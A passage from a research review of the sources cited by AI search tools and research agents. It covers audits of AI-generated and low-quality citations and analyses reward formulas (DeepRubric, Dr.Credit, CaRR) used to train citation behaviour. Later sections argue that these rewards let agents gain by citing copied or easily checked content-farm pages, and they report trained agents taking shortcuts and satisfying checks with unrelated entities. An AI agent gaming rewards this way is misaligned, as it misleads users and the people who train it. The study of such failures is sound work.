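For that report, Graphite took 100 search terms in each of ten subjects, such as food, travel and technology, and turned them into questions. It counted a cited article as AI-generated if Surfer attributed more than half of the text to AI, the same rule it used for articles in Google's results. Under this rule, an article with a human-written body and an AI-written introduction would usually count as human, but GPTZero might well label it "Mixed", which Druck and Smith count as AI.

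The two reports' figures, 18 and 39 percent, conflict less than they appear to. Druck and Smith took their editorial questions from the same collection of search terms, and the AI share for those questions was 20.6 percent in January 2026. Most of the apparent jump therefore seems to come from adding hundreds of "best X" questions, and less of it from the change of detector and a few months of growth. The rise between January and June 2026 is better evidence of growth, because Druck and Smith used the same questions and rule both times.

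However, AI-generated articles made up 27.5 percent of citations for editorial questions and 45.8 percent for "best X" questions in the newer count, which undermines Graphite's conclusion that such articles largely do not appear in ChatGPT. Graphite still drew that conclusion in its 2026 report on the wider web, relying on the earlier study.

Graphite is a marketing firm whose clients want to appear in AI answers, and some of the "best X" questions came from a tool it uses to track how brands do in those answers. This is a reason to doubt that the sample is typical, but probably not to doubt the counts, since a firm that wanted to promote or discredit AI content would be unlikely to publish both 18 percent and 42.7 percent.

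The highest figure comes from Ahrefs, which sells SEO software. Its *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing* reports that 87.8 percent of the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews are "at least AI-assisted". That includes pages with any detectable AI involvement, so a journalist's article with one AI-polished paragraph could count. By a similarly broad standard, Ahrefs found AI content in 74 percent of new web pages. The 87.8 percent figure is therefore not comparable with the other counts, and it is of very little use for estimating how many cited pages an AI wrote from start to finish.

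Ahrefs also found a correlation of 0.017 between the percentage of AI text on a page and its position among the citations, so AI Overviews do not seem to rank AI-heavy pages higher or lower once they have chosen them.

### Why the counts don't measure harm

Neither Allaham and Diakopoulos nor Druck and Smith checked the claims on the flagged pages against evidence, so the 16 percent figure doesn't measure the share of citations that are bad. The error rate on the flagged pages could be higher than on the rest, or about the same.

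Counting also gives every citation equal weight. An AI-generated page matters much more when it is the only source for a drug dose than when it gives an election date that four official pages also give, where removing it wouldn't change the answer. Measuring the effect of the flagged pages would mean removing them, asking the tool the same question again, and checking whether the answer got better or worse.

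The counts can also miss harm, because a false page written by a person, such as Thomas Germain's invented hot dog ranking, does not add to the AI share. If a search tool replaced all its AI-generated citations with pages like that, it would appear to have improved.

The 41 pages from biologyinsights.com, 33 of which Copilot cited in answers about health, would be a good place to start testing whether AI-generated pages contain more errors than human-written ones. Clinicians could check the claims on those pages, and on human-written pages cited for the same questions, without knowing which were AI-generated. Even a modest difference in error rates would be more informative than another estimate of how many pages are AI-generated.

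### No counts for deep research reports

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI-written pages among the citations of deep research agents, such as those from OpenAI and Google. All the figures above are for AI search tools.

Existing audits of deep research agents examine problems other than AI-written sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) tests whether the cited URLs exist, and *DeepTRACE* (2025) examines how the agents use citations and evidence. An AI-generated page can pass both tests because it exists and may well support the claim.

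Research agents could cite a higher or lower share of AI-generated pages than search tools do. An agent runs more searches, often narrower ones, and probably reaches further into the long tail, where most of the AI-generated citations were. But it also has more chances to compare pages and discard the poor ones. The share matters more for agents because they cite many pages. The agents in the audit of cited addresses gave 41 and 113 addresses per query. At a rate of 16 percent, about 7 and 18 of these would be AI-generated.

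Counting the AI-generated pages among an agent's citations would be cheap. For *DeGenTWeb*, He, Govindan and colleagues paid about $100 to run 1,320 pages through Pangram. At that rate, checking 100 reports with 113 citations each would cost less than $1,000. It would also be useful to check the pages that the agent opened but did not cite. If AI-generated pages were as common among those as among the cited pages, the agent would be passing along whatever its search engine returned. If they were much more common among the uncited pages, the agent would already be screening some of them out.

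## Audits of the quality of the pages that AI search tools cite

Allaham and Diakopoulos counted citations to AI-generated pages. Other researchers have graded the quality of cited pages, whether or not AI wrote them, and found large differences between AI search tools.

### How CITETRACE scores a citation

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents CITETRACE, the largest dataset of this kind. It starts from 11,200 questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. The researchers took 400 questions from each of 28 forums, on subjects such as medicine, law, cooking and programming, where a good answer takes expertise and companies have a reason to influence it. Between March 26 and April 9, 2026, they gave the question titles to ten models with web search, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity.

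The answers contained about 1.27 million citations. The researchers could retrieve the page for 63 percent of them, and had 761,495 left to score after removing code fragments and other unusable text. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the classifier. Its classifications matched those of the majority of three human annotators in 83 to 91 percent of test cases, depending on the task. Each citation got three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

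The first score measures how well a page fits the user's intent. For example, a promotional page gets 1 for a factual question but 3 for a question that compares alternatives.

The second is for source suitability, meaning whether this type of source is credible enough. It comes from a fixed table with ten subjects and six types of source, including these rows:

| Subject of the page | Official | Research | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
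|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Science | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Programming | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Shopping and travel | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The third score, fidelity, measures how accurately the citing sentence reflects the page. It is 5 if the page contains the claim, 4 if the answer overstates what the page says, 3 (still a pass) if the page contradicts the claim, 2 if the page is only loosely related and 1 if the claim isn't there.

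The suitability table is a sensible rule of thumb. Ten specialists per subject rated its cells independently, and their consensus was always within two points of the table. But the table uses the type of source as a stand-in for the quality of the page, so it excludes a physicist's careful blog post about physics and accepts a careless news article. A content farm that imitates a newspaper could also count as news if its articles carry a name and a date.

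Pages about shopping and travel can't fail, because their lowest possible score is 3. The tour company's post about the nonexistent Weldborough hot springs would pass, and so would the affiliate pages that fill search results for "best headphones". Scores also depend on the subject of the cited page rather than the question, so a page selling fish oil could pass as shopping even if the user had asked about a medical risk.

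### Unsuitable and unfaithful citations

By these measures, 27.1 percent of the citations came from unsuitable sources, 30.6 percent were unfaithful and 5.1 percent didn't fit the user's intent. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2 percent of the citations and companies 21.1 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for official institutions and 8.8 percent for research papers. For most of the unfaithful citations, the claim did not appear on the cited page at all.

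Seo and colleagues' figures suggest that fidelity and suitability failures occur together somewhat less often than chance would predict, although they argue that all three kinds of failure are independent. They base this on the 0.42 percent of citations that failed in all three ways, which is exactly the product of the three rates. But they also report that 22.2 percent of citations failed only on fidelity, 19.8 percent only on suitability and 2.2 percent only on intent. Combined with the totals, this means that about 6.6 percent failed on both fidelity and suitability, compared with the 8.3 percent expected if the two were independent.

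It also follows that about 49 percent of the citations were faithful to a suitable source, and about 20 percent were faithful to an unsuitable one. Three-quarters of the citations to unsuitable sources would therefore pass the check used in citation-support rewards, which only compares the claim with the page.

A model that does better on one of these failures can also do worse on the other. Only 8.0 percent of GPT-5's citations were unsuitable, but 42.3 percent were unfaithful. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 30.1 percent and 12.3 percent. GPT-5 took 41.8 percent of its citations from official institutions, while Claude Haiku took 31.8 percent from blogs and social media. One possible explanation is that GPT-5 writes more from memory and then attaches a reputable page on the same subject, but the study doesn't test this.

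The trade-off does not always hold. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro had 18.0 percent unfaithful citations, compared with 34.1 percent for the plain Sonar model, while their rates of unsuitable citations were within two percentage points of each other. The ten models also come from only five providers, so the pattern is based on roughly five independent cases.

Some of the gap in fidelity may come from how the researchers extracted the citing text. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the last two sentences before each citation marker. If the page was meant to support only the second sentence, the grader could mark the citation unfaithful because of the first. For Anthropic and Google, they used text that the provider's API links to the page. The paper names Anthropic's field as "cited_text", which in that API holds an excerpt from the source, not the answer. If the researchers scored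 that excerpt, they were largely comparing the page with itself, and Claude's low failure rate would mean little. The extraction method can't explain all the differences, because Sonar Reasoning Pro's 18.0 percent came from the same method as GPT-5's 42.3 percent.

The researchers also kept only the first 50,000 characters of each page. A claim based on text past that point in a long government report would look invented, which could count against a model that cites many official sources.

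Seo and colleagues also could not retrieve 68 percent of the cited forum pages and 55 percent of the cited pages on blogs and social media, mostly because the sites block bots, so they treat their failure rates as lower bounds. This is reasonable for medical and legal pages, where forums and blogs score 1. But forum pages about programming score 5, and about a quarter of the citations that could not be retrieved pointed to PDFs and office documents, many of which were probably research papers or official reports. The overall rate of unsuitable citations could therefore be higher or lower than 27.1 percent.

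### Differences between providers

Models from the same provider had similar failure rates. Provider differences explained 96 percent of the variance in suitability and in fit with intent, and 88 percent of the variance in fidelity. These percentages describe differences between the ten models, not between individual citations. They also overstate the effect of provider, because sorting ten unrelated models into five pairs at random would explain 44 percent of the variance on average (4/9).

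Even so, the two models in each pair scored similarly. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, for example, differed by 2.6 points on fidelity and 6.3 points on suitability, much less than GPT-5 and Claude Haiku did. Seo and colleagues suggest that this is because both models in a pair use the same search system. But the paired models also share a developer and training methods, and the researchers extracted their citations in the same way. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the search system from that of the model.

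Citation quality also seems to vary with the number of citations in an answer. Unfaithful citations fell from about 35 percent in the answers with the fewest citations to 28 percent in those with the most, while unsuitable ones rose from about 22 to 31 percent. The rise may mean that a model runs out of good sources as it adds citations.

The comparisons within providers don't support that conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7 citations per answer and Claude Haiku averaged 5.3, yet their rates of unfaithful citations differed by less than 0.8 points and their rates of unsuitable citations by 1.6 points. Perplexity's reasoning model gave about half as many citations as Sonar, and its citations were much more faithful, which is the opposite of the overall pattern. That pattern may simply reflect which models cite the most. Claude Sonnet supplied 17 percent of all the scored citations,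 and it had a low rate of unfaithful citations and a high rate of unsuitable ones.

An answer with more citations has more chances to contain a bad one. The share of answers with at least one failed citation ranged from 71 percent for Claude Haiku to 96 percent for xAI's reasoning model. Some citations matter much less than others, so an answer with a failed citation did not necessarily mislead the user.

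### SourceBench and plain search

CITETRACE doesn't compare AI search tools with an ordinary search engine, so it can't show whether they choose better or worse pages than a person would find on Google. *SourceBench* includes that comparison. Jin and colleagues took 100 questions, 20 each on shopping, multi-step reasoning, fact-checking, debates and everyday community topics. They submitted the questions to eight language models with web search, to Google, and to Exa, Tavily and Gensee, three search tools made for AI systems. For Google, they used the top five results.

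A language model gave each page eight scores from 1 to 5. The three content scores (relevance, factual accuracy and objectivity) counted 1.5 times as much as the others. GPT-5 came first with 89.1 out of 100, followed by Grok 4.1 Fast with 83.4 and Gensee with 81.8. Google was seventh with 79.9 and Tavily last with 78.3.

GPT-5's sources were about as relevant as Google's (3.92 compared with 3.95 out of 5), but they scored higher for factual accuracy (4.77 compared with 4.22), objectivity (4.55 compared with 3.78) and clear ownership (4.79 compared with 3.88). Both systems were searching the public web, so poor sourcing isn't inevitable. CITETRACE, which used different questions and a different grading method, also found that GPT-5 tends to cite authoritative sources.

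GPT-5's sources overlapped least with the first five pages of Google results, so it did more than pick the best of what Google ranks highly. But looking beyond those results doesn't guarantee better sources. Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly below Google, though only 21 percent of its sources appeared in them.

The ranking below GPT-5 is uncertain because the other eleven systems are within about five points of each other and the human check on the grades was small. Two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand, and the researchers used the same pages to choose examples to show the grading model. The model's average error, between 0.37 and 0.91 points depending on the score, could therefore be larger on new pages.

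A page gets full marks for factual accuracy when it backs its claims with primary sources, so this score doesn't measure whether the claims are true either. An AI-written fact check that cites plenty of sources but reaches the wrong conclusion, like the two factually.co articles about the Chicago pastor, might score well.

There is also a conflict of interest, because one of the paper's authors is affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool did best of the three made for AI systems. This matters most for an experiment in which Jin and colleagues combined two DeepSeek models, one with reasoning and one without, with either Tavily or Gensee. They report that the model without reasoning did best of all when it used Gensee, and conclude that good search can replace reasoning. However, the totals they print for this experiment don't follow the formula from their main ranking. Applying that formula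 to the eight scores gives these totals:

| DeepSeek model | With Tavily | With Gensee |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 79.0 | 85.4 |
| With reasoning | 85.6 | 83.4 |

The combination that came first is now second by 0.2 points, which is too small a difference to mean much. Without reasoning, switching from Tavily to Gensee raised the source quality score by more than six points, and adding reasoning to Tavily raised it by about the same amount.

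That second result counts against Seo and colleagues' view that source selection is largely outside the model's control. In one laptop search that Jin and colleagues traced, each of Tavily's results covered only one of the user's requirements, so the reasoning model searched again for the missing ones. Research agents also search repeatedly, so their judgment may matter more than CITETRACE suggests. However, the evidence comes from one family of models and 100 questions.

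### Google's AI Overviews and the results below them

Google shows its AI Overviews on the same page as its ordinary results, so the two are easy to compare. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. They scored each source's domain from 0 to 1 with a measure that combines expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook 0.407.

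The domains cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the results on the first page. But few people read the whole page, and the advantage disappears when the comparison covers only the top results:

| Ordinary results included | AI Overview citations | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First 3 | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First 5 | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First 10 | 0.730 | 0.696 |
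| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The figures for AI Overviews vary slightly between rows because each row covers a somewhat different set of searches. The first pages averaged about 32 links, and half of these links led to social media, video sites and similar platforms, compared with 14 percent of the links in AI Overviews. Much of the AI Overviews' advantage over the whole page therefore seems to come from citing fewer social media posts. An agent that opens only the top three ordinary results would get slightly more credible domains than the AI Overview cites.

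The measure also covers only 60 percent of the addresses that AI Overviews cited and 49 percent of those on the first page of search results. A new content farm probably has no rating, so citing it wouldn't lower the average. When Xu and colleagues tried a different measure, based on links between news sites, they found no significant difference between the two groups. About half of their sample was about sports because they used trending searches.

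Results were less favorable for health questions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews with the top five ordinary results for 3,611 health questions searched in September 2026. The cited pages did worse on four of six criteria, such as having a qualified author or trusted institution and disclosing funding, but the differences were small, at most 0.19 standard deviations. AI Overviews cited more commercial health sites, such as WebMD and Healthline, while the ordinary results included more pages from government and academic health services.

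The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. AI Overviews cite sources that are about as credible as the top five results, or slightly less so. Agnoli and colleagues have the advantage of grading pages instead of domains, but their script checks for features that a content farm can easily add, such as dates, references and named authors.

The studies differ much more on fidelity. Xu and colleagues found that 11 percent of claims lacked proper support, while Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 43 percent of the cited statements they could check were unsupported. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the AI Overview cited, even one attached to a different sentence, which makes their test easier to pass than CITETRACE's. The health questions were also longer and more complicated than most trending searches.

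### Whether better sources lead to better answers

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the answers, using criteria that physicians wrote for each question. The quality of the cited pages was barely correlated with the answers' scores. Answers scored slightly higher when their pages did better on authority and on deferring to doctors (correlation 0.10), and slightly lower when their pages were more open about authorship, funding and dates (−0.05). AI Overviews with no citations earned 40.4 percent of the available points for accuracy and completeness, about the same as the 39.2 percent for the rest.

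Google's model may have answered largely from memory and made little use of the pages it cited. The script's scores could also be too crude to show a real relationship between source quality and correctness. In either case, a high score for source quality is not good evidence that the answer is correct.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, found more encouraging results when they checked answers against official records. They asked GPT-5.6 Terra to recommend doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisers in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas, with and without web search. With search, 35.8 percent of the citations for nursing homes went to government sites, mostly Care Compare, where Medicare publishes its ratings. The recommended homes that the researchers could identify averaged 4.44 stars out of 5, compared with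 3.40 without search and 2.88 for all homes in those areas.

For doctors, only 0.3 percent of the citations went to government sites. Most went to booking pages and health systems' marketing pages. Search still made it much more likely that the recommended doctors were real, raising the share who matched Medicare's records for the right city from 11 to 64 percent. There was no clear sign that the recommended doctors were better than average, but Medicare's quality scores cover too few doctors for a firm conclusion.

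This fits the idea that official sources lead to better recommendations, but the comparison covers only a few kinds of service. The citations also don't prove which pages influenced the model, so searching could have improved the nursing-home recommendations through pages it didn't cite.

Some of the nursing-home citations went to SEO sites that copy Care Compare's data onto their own commercial pages. Ibrahim and Zaki don't report how many. An answer based on a correct, up-to-date copy gives the right star rating. But a copy may be out of date, and it adds no independent evidence, because it and Care Compare both take the rating from the same original record, their evidence root.

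CITETRACE's table would probably class a copy as a company page on a medical subject and give it a 2, which is a failing score. A fidelity check would pass it because the nursing home's rating appears on the page. In this case, the agent can easily find the better source by looking up the same home on Care Compare.

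## Why a reward for supported citations does not penalize poor sources

An agent trained with a reward for supported citations can receive as much reward for citing a page that copied a nursing-home rating as for citing Medicare's own page. Several published rewards for research agents work this way.

Rewards for supported citations use a test from earlier evaluations. In 2023, Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced ALCE, a benchmark in which models answer questions from a fixed collection of passages and cite them. ALCE measures citation recall (whether the cited passages together support a statement) and citation precision (whether any of them are irrelevant). The models did not choose the passages in the collection, so there was little reason to grade its quality. A research agent chooses its own pages from the open web, but the rewards still use much the same test.

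### What each grader reads

*DR Tulu* (2025), a training method for agents that write long reports, turned these measures into a reward. A language model grades each claim against the snippets it cites, and the agent earns extra if its citation codes match snippets that it really retrieved. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, adapted this reward as follows:

citation score = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × format

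F1 is the harmonic mean of a claim's recall and precision. Recall is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't support it. Precision is 1 if the snippets contain key information about the claim and 0 otherwise. A partly supported claim with a relevant snippet gets 0.67, which is (2 × 0.5 × 1) / 1.5. A claim that needs a citation and has none gets 0. The format part rewards valid codes, citations spread throughout the report, and up to six different sources.

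The citation score makes up 20 percent of DeepRubric's total reward. Another 50 percent comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for what the report should contain, and the remaining 30 percent depends on the output's format and the number of searches. The citation grader reads the user's question, one statement and the cited snippet. Under its instructions, a statement is fully supported if it and the snippet are "almost identical" in the relevant parts.

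Dr.Credit, the system of Zhu, Wang and colleagues, uses a similar formula:

citation score = 0.4 × valid codes + 0.6 × support

Here the citation score makes up 15 percent of the reward for the finished report, and the rubric makes up 70 percent. When a claim cites several pages, the support score depends on how well they support it together and how many support it individually, so adding irrelevant pages lowers the score. The grader is instructed to ignore the source's authority. Unlike DeepRubric's grader, it must accept an equivalent paraphrase as full support.

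Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, describe a reward called CaRR for hard questions with short answers. Before training, a language model splits each question into statements about single facts, with placeholders for the people, places and other things that the agent has to identify. After each attempt, a grader checks whether the agent named them, whether the cited pages fully support each statement, and whether the supported statements connect to the final answer. The share of statements that pass all three checks goes into this formula:

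reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (share / highest share in the group)

"Correct" is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, so a wrong answer earns nothing, however well the agent supports it. The grader also has to list the URLs of the pages with the evidence, but its instructions don't require it to consider what kind of pages they are.

| Reward | What the citation grader reads | Instruction about the source | Most that citations can contribute |
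|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRubric | Question, statement, cited snippet | None | 20% |
| Dr.Credit | Claim, text of the cited pages | Disregard its authority | 15% |
| CaRR | Statements, contents of the cited pages | List the addresses | 30%, if the answer is correct |

### Why two pages can get the same score

In DeepRubric and Dr.Credit, the support score is a function of the claim and the cited text (plus the question, in DeepRubric):

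support = f(claim, text)

If two pages contain the same passage, the agent gets the same support score for citing either one, even if one is a government database and the other is a site that copied the database two years ago. This part of the reward therefore can't train an agent to prefer the original. In CaRR, the grader could in principle react to a page's address, but it has no instruction to do so.

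An agent also has reasons to stop at the first page that supports its claim. In CaRR, an attempt that exceeds the limit on tokens or tool calls gets a reward of 0, even if it had found the right answer. Dr.Credit allows at most 20 turns, and the report and everything the agent reads must fit into about 32,000 tokens. An agent that already has a supporting page can reach these limits while looking for a better one, and finding one won't raise its citation score.

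DeepRubric's format score even gives a small bonus for citing copies. Suppose a report's only source is a manufacturer's page, cited for a camera's specifications. If the agent adds three affiliate pages that reprint the same numbers, the report has four sources with the same evidence root. The format score rises by 0.2 × 3/6, or 0.1, and the total reward rises by 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.008.

*STAMP* (2026) gives more targeted feedback during training by passing credit for supported citations back to the searches that first found the pages. This should help an agent learn which searches work. But if the agent cites a content farm page that supports its claim, the search that found that page also gets credit.

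### Why an easily checked page can score higher

The reward is the same for citing either of two pages with the same text. But real pages differ, and an agent may get a higher score for citing one that states the claim in a single plain sentence than for citing a long report or a table.

One reason is that a plain statement in a short article is easier to find. CaRR's tool for opening pages shows only the first 10,000 characters, and the grader can use only text that the agent has brought up. If a number is in an appendix to a long report, the agent has to search the report for the right keyword. If a short article gives the number in its first paragraph, the agent sees it on opening the page.

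The grader may also find a claim easier to confirm from a poor source than from a good one. Suppose an agent writes that a nursing home has one of the ten highest ratings in its county. The official table lists every home's rating, so the claim follows from the table, but the table doesn't state it. Dr.Credit instructs its grader not to infer missing facts and to give the lower score when in doubt. The grader might well rate the table as partial support, and a blog post that states the claim outright as full support. In DeepRubric, moving every claim in a report from partial to full support raises the total reward by 0.04 (0.33 × 0.6 × 0.2).

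Wording an answer like its source also helps it earn the reward. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that models trained with rewards for faithfulness to sources learn to copy the sources' wording, and that common defenses only shift the problem. If copying is rewarded, sentences that an agent can copy straight into an answer are more useful to it than ones it has to interpret. DeepRubric probably strengthens this effect because it defines full support as near-identical text.

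Dr.Credit also gives a search step credit for the snippets of results that the agent never opens. The step earns 0.1 for each rubric criterion that a snippet helps to meet, but the snippet has to state a complete, unambiguous fact. The grader's instructions exclude descriptions of studies or pages, and "promising sources". A content farm's snippet may well state the fact, while an official report's snippet often just describes the report.

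There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Content farms often stretch a little information over many paragraphs, while a research paper states its main result in the abstract. Dr.Credit has a second model extract the relevant evidence from each page, which removes some of the disadvantage of long documents. An agent can also raise its support score without changing sources, by writing a more careful sentence that the official report fully supports. That would be a good outcome, but the reward doesn't determine whether an agent learns to do this or to switch to a weaker source.

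Easily checked pages therefore probably have an advantage for some kinds of claims, particularly those that depend on tables, calculations or long documents. This advantage does not follow from the formulas alone, as the equal score for identical text does.

### How a small difference affects training

Suppose an agent answers the same question eight times and is scored with Dr.Credit's reward. It relies on an official report in four attempts and on a content-farm page in the other four. The support scores below are made up, but the weights are real.

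| | Official report | Content-farm page |
|---|---|---|
| Valid codes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Support | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Citation score | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.82 | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.97 |
| Contribution to the total (× 0.15) | 0.1230 | 0.1455 |

The difference in the total is 0.0225, on a scale from 0 to 1. That looks negligible, but the size of the raw difference isn't what drives training. Dr.Credit, like many similar systems, first converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how an attempt compares with the others in its group:

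advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the eight attempts are equal in every other respect, the content-farm attempts each earn a reward 0.01125 above the average and the others 0.01125 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.0120, gives advantages of +0.94 and −0.94. The advantages would be the same if the difference in reward were ten times as large, because the standard deviation would also be ten times as large.

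Training reinforces rare choices even more strongly. If only one of the eight attempts had used the content-farm page, that attempt's advantage would be +2.47, and the others would each get −0.35. The advantage applies to everything the agent wrote in that attempt, including the query that found the page and the decision to open it.

In practice, eight attempts rarely differ only in their choice of source. If their rubric scores have a standard deviation of about 7 points out of 100, this adds a standard deviation of about 0.05 to the total reward. When this variation is unrelated to the choice of source, the average advantage of the content-farm attempts falls from 0.94 to about 0.22. This much weaker signal still matters because unrelated variation tends to cancel out over the 6,400 groups of attempts in training.

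A modest improvement in the report's content would also outweigh the difference. The rubric counts for 70 percent of the reward, so a report that scores 3.2 points higher out of 100 on the rubric makes up the whole 0.0225. If the official report contains details that count toward the rubric score and are missing from the content-farm page, the attempts that used the official report could easily earn a higher reward.

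Some rewards remove this safeguard by normalizing each part separately. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, train an agent with this formula:

advantage = 2 × answer + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy

Coverage is a grader's score for whether the cited documents contain all the facts needed to reach the answer, and redundancy is a penalty for irrelevant citations. Each part of the reward is normalized with its own average and standard deviation, so a small difference in coverage can count as much as a large one, regardless of the other parts. Suppose half of the attempts are correct with a coverage of 0.80, and the other half are wrong with a coverage of 0.81. If redundancy is equal, correctness and coverage give the wrong answers an advantage of −2 + 3 = 1, which is higher than the correct answers' 2 − 3 = −1.

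This case is unlikely, because the grader knows the right answer and the facts behind it, and attempts that cite those facts will usually be correct. The agent also searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which contains no content farms and predates ChatGPT. But on the open web, the same formula would create a strong training signal from even tiny differences in how easily a grader can check a page.

### What the rest of the reward can catch

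The citation score is only one part of these rewards, and the other parts penalize some bad sources. If an agent tells a user to bathe in hot springs in Weldborough, which has none, and its answer doesn't match the answer key, CaRR gives it no reward, however clearly the tour company's post supports the claim. A rubric can also penalize a false claim. In Dr.Credit, if the claim lowers one of ten equally weighted criteria from full marks to zero, the reward falls by 0.07, about three times what the agent gained from easier support in the illustration.

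This protection covers only the claims someone has thought to check. CaRR compares the final answer with a key, but it checks the names an agent gives for the intermediate steps only against the pages the agent cites. A long report can also contain dozens of claims that no criterion covers. A correct answer is weak evidence of a good source, since an affiliate page or an outdated copy often has the right number.

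In one successful example from Zhang, Lv and colleagues, the agent had to find the nationality of a journalist whom a Soviet spy had helped with research for a novel. It correctly answered that he was Australian. To identify the spy's husband and describe his career, it relied on a personal blog and a page from Fandom, which hosts fan-written wikis. According to the question, the husband had also blown his cover to a group of foreign officers. The agent noticed that its source mentioned only an old acquaintance, but cited it anyway. For the journalist, it cited a review in the magazine History Today. The weaker sources may be accurate, and the example doesn't show that better ones were available, but the reward gave the agent no incentive to look for them.

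The rubric could require good sources directly, for example by including a criterion that a report cite the original study. DeepRubric's criteria are only factual (whether the report contains certain information) or logical (whether it makes a certain comparison or draws a certain conclusion). Dr.Credit uses the same criteria. Adding one about sources would not be enough there, because the agent marks its citations with codes such as W3, and the rubric grader's prompt has no field for the corresponding web addresses. A report could meet the new criterion only by naming its sources in the text, and the grader would have to accept those names without checking them.

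Another possibility is that agents learn to choose good sources before reinforcement learning begins. Zhu, Wang and colleagues first trained their agent on 1,505 research sessions by a stronger model, which was instructed to gather "authoritative evidence". The agent may have learned to prefer authoritative sources from these examples. However, its own instructions don't mention authority, and the reinforcement learning that followed had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so nothing in the training would have preserved this preference if it didn't raise the reward.

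Dr.Credit also has a grader that receives page addresses. It assesses each page the agent opens and gives 0.2 or 0.5 for every criterion on which the page adds something new. Its instructions allow credit for "a materially stronger source" even when the information isn't new. An agent that has found a claim on a content farm could therefore earn credit for then opening the official report.

But the total reward can depend on which page the agent opens first. If it opens the content farm first and the page clearly states the fact, it could earn 0.5, then another 0.2 for the official report. If it opens the official report first, it could earn 0.5 and then nothing for the content farm. Starting with the better source can therefore earn less in total, unless the grader gives the content farm a lower score when it is opened first. The grader's instructions would permit this, because the highest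 level requires "well-supported evidence".

Researchers could measure how much web addresses affect a grader's scores when it hasn't been instructed to consider them. They could give the grader the same claim and passage twice, once with a government address and once with a known content farm's address, and compare the scores. If the scores differed, a reward like CaRR would contain a hidden preference for certain sources. That preference could be helpful, but it could also penalize small businesses' own pages.

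### What training runs have measured

The argument above is about incentives and doesn't show whether agents actually come to cite worse sources. No one seems to have published a comparison of the quality of an agent's sources before and after training with one of these rewards.

The available results show that agents respond to what a reward measures. Zhang, Lv and colleagues compared three versions of a 30-billion-parameter agent on BrowseComp questions, each of which broke down into about ten statements.

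| Version of the agent | Pages cited | Statements supported |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Trained on correct answers only | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Trained with CaRR | 4.3 | 6.6 |

Training on correct answers alone made the agent support fewer statements, apparently because it learned to take shortcuts. CaRR reversed this. When the researchers trained a smaller agent without requiring supported statements to connect to the final answer, it learned to satisfy individual statements with people or places unrelated to the answer. Its accuracy on BrowseComp was 15.1 percent, compared with 17.5 percent with the requirement. Agents could presumably learn to exploit the lack of a check on sources in the same way.

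But training doesn't always worsen a habit that the reward doesn't measure. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) examined how often agents cite a passage that didn't produce the sentence it is attached to. One of the agents, Search-R1, was trained to search using rewards for correct answers only. Across four sets of questions, its rate of such citations was between 1.2 percentage points lower and 4.3 points higher than the untrained model's, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A fairly large change is still possible, since the confidence interval for the largest difference runs from −0.5 to 9.7 points.

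These two results suggest different outcomes for source quality. If the reward doesn't depend on source quality, agents might keep choosing sources as they did before training, as Search-R1 apparently did. But if easily checked pages earn more reward, agents should gradually shift toward them. The trade-off between fidelity and suitability that Seo and colleagues found among commercial models is consistent with such a shift, but it has other possible explanations, and the companies haven't published their rewards.

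Existing agents are less informative than they could be because of their training material. DeepRubric's agent searched only Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers during reinforcement learning, so it can't have learned to prefer content farms there, and it had no practice avoiding them before its developers tested it on the open web. Dr.Credit's agent trained on live Google results, which makes it the better candidate for a test. But its questions came from DeepRubric, so they were about subjects that Wikipedia or scientific papers cover, for which good pages are relatively easy to find.

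Zhang, Fan and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own method, misinformation in the material an agent searches can shape what the agent treats as true. Using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for those searches limits that risk. Replacing it with the open web would make training more realistic, but would also give the agent far more chances to earn rewards with poor sources.

A test would train two agents from the same starting model, one with the citation score and one without. Both would answer the same questions using a saved set of search results, so that changes on the web couldn't affect the comparison. People who didn't know which agent had cited a page would rate whether it was a suitable source. Detecting a rise in unsuitable citations from 27 to 32 percent would require about 1,300 citations from each agent, and probably more, because citations in the same report tend to resemble each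 other. Rating them would be a small job compared with the training, which took about 64 hours on 16 processors for Dr.Credit.

### Evaluations that leave out the source

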